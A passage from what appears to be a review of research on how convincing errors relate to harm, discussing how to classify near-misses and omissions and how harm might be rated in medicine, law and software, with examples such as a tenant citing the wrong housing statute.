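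A study that grouped omissions with near-misses could find that convincing errors do the most harm even if near-misses contributed nothing to that result. To avoid this, researchers would have to classify each error before comparing plausibility with harm. Some errors would be hard to classify, such as the oxycodone error, which omits one abbreviation but also replaces one dosing schedule with a closely related one.

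### Law and software

None of the studies reviewed here rated both the plausibility and the harm of naturally occurring errors in law or software. Sekwenz and colleagues tried to measure over-removal and misrouting after users reported illegal posts, but neither measure showed which wrong legal categories did more harm.

Software errors should be easier to study in one respect, because official tests can identify many faulty programs without an expert. But the number of failed tests is a poor measure of harm. The same small mistake in a loop might leave one item off a shopping list or one employee off a payroll. Someone who knows how people will use the program would have to rate the harm.

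In law, the harm of a near-miss often depends on whether someone else corrects it. If a tenant cites the wrong housing statute in a letter, a court may still apply the right one. But a tenant who relies on the wrong statute for the deadline to bring a claim could miss the real, earlier deadline and lose the case. The two errors could look equally convincing to the tenant, so a study would need lawyers to rate the consequences of each.
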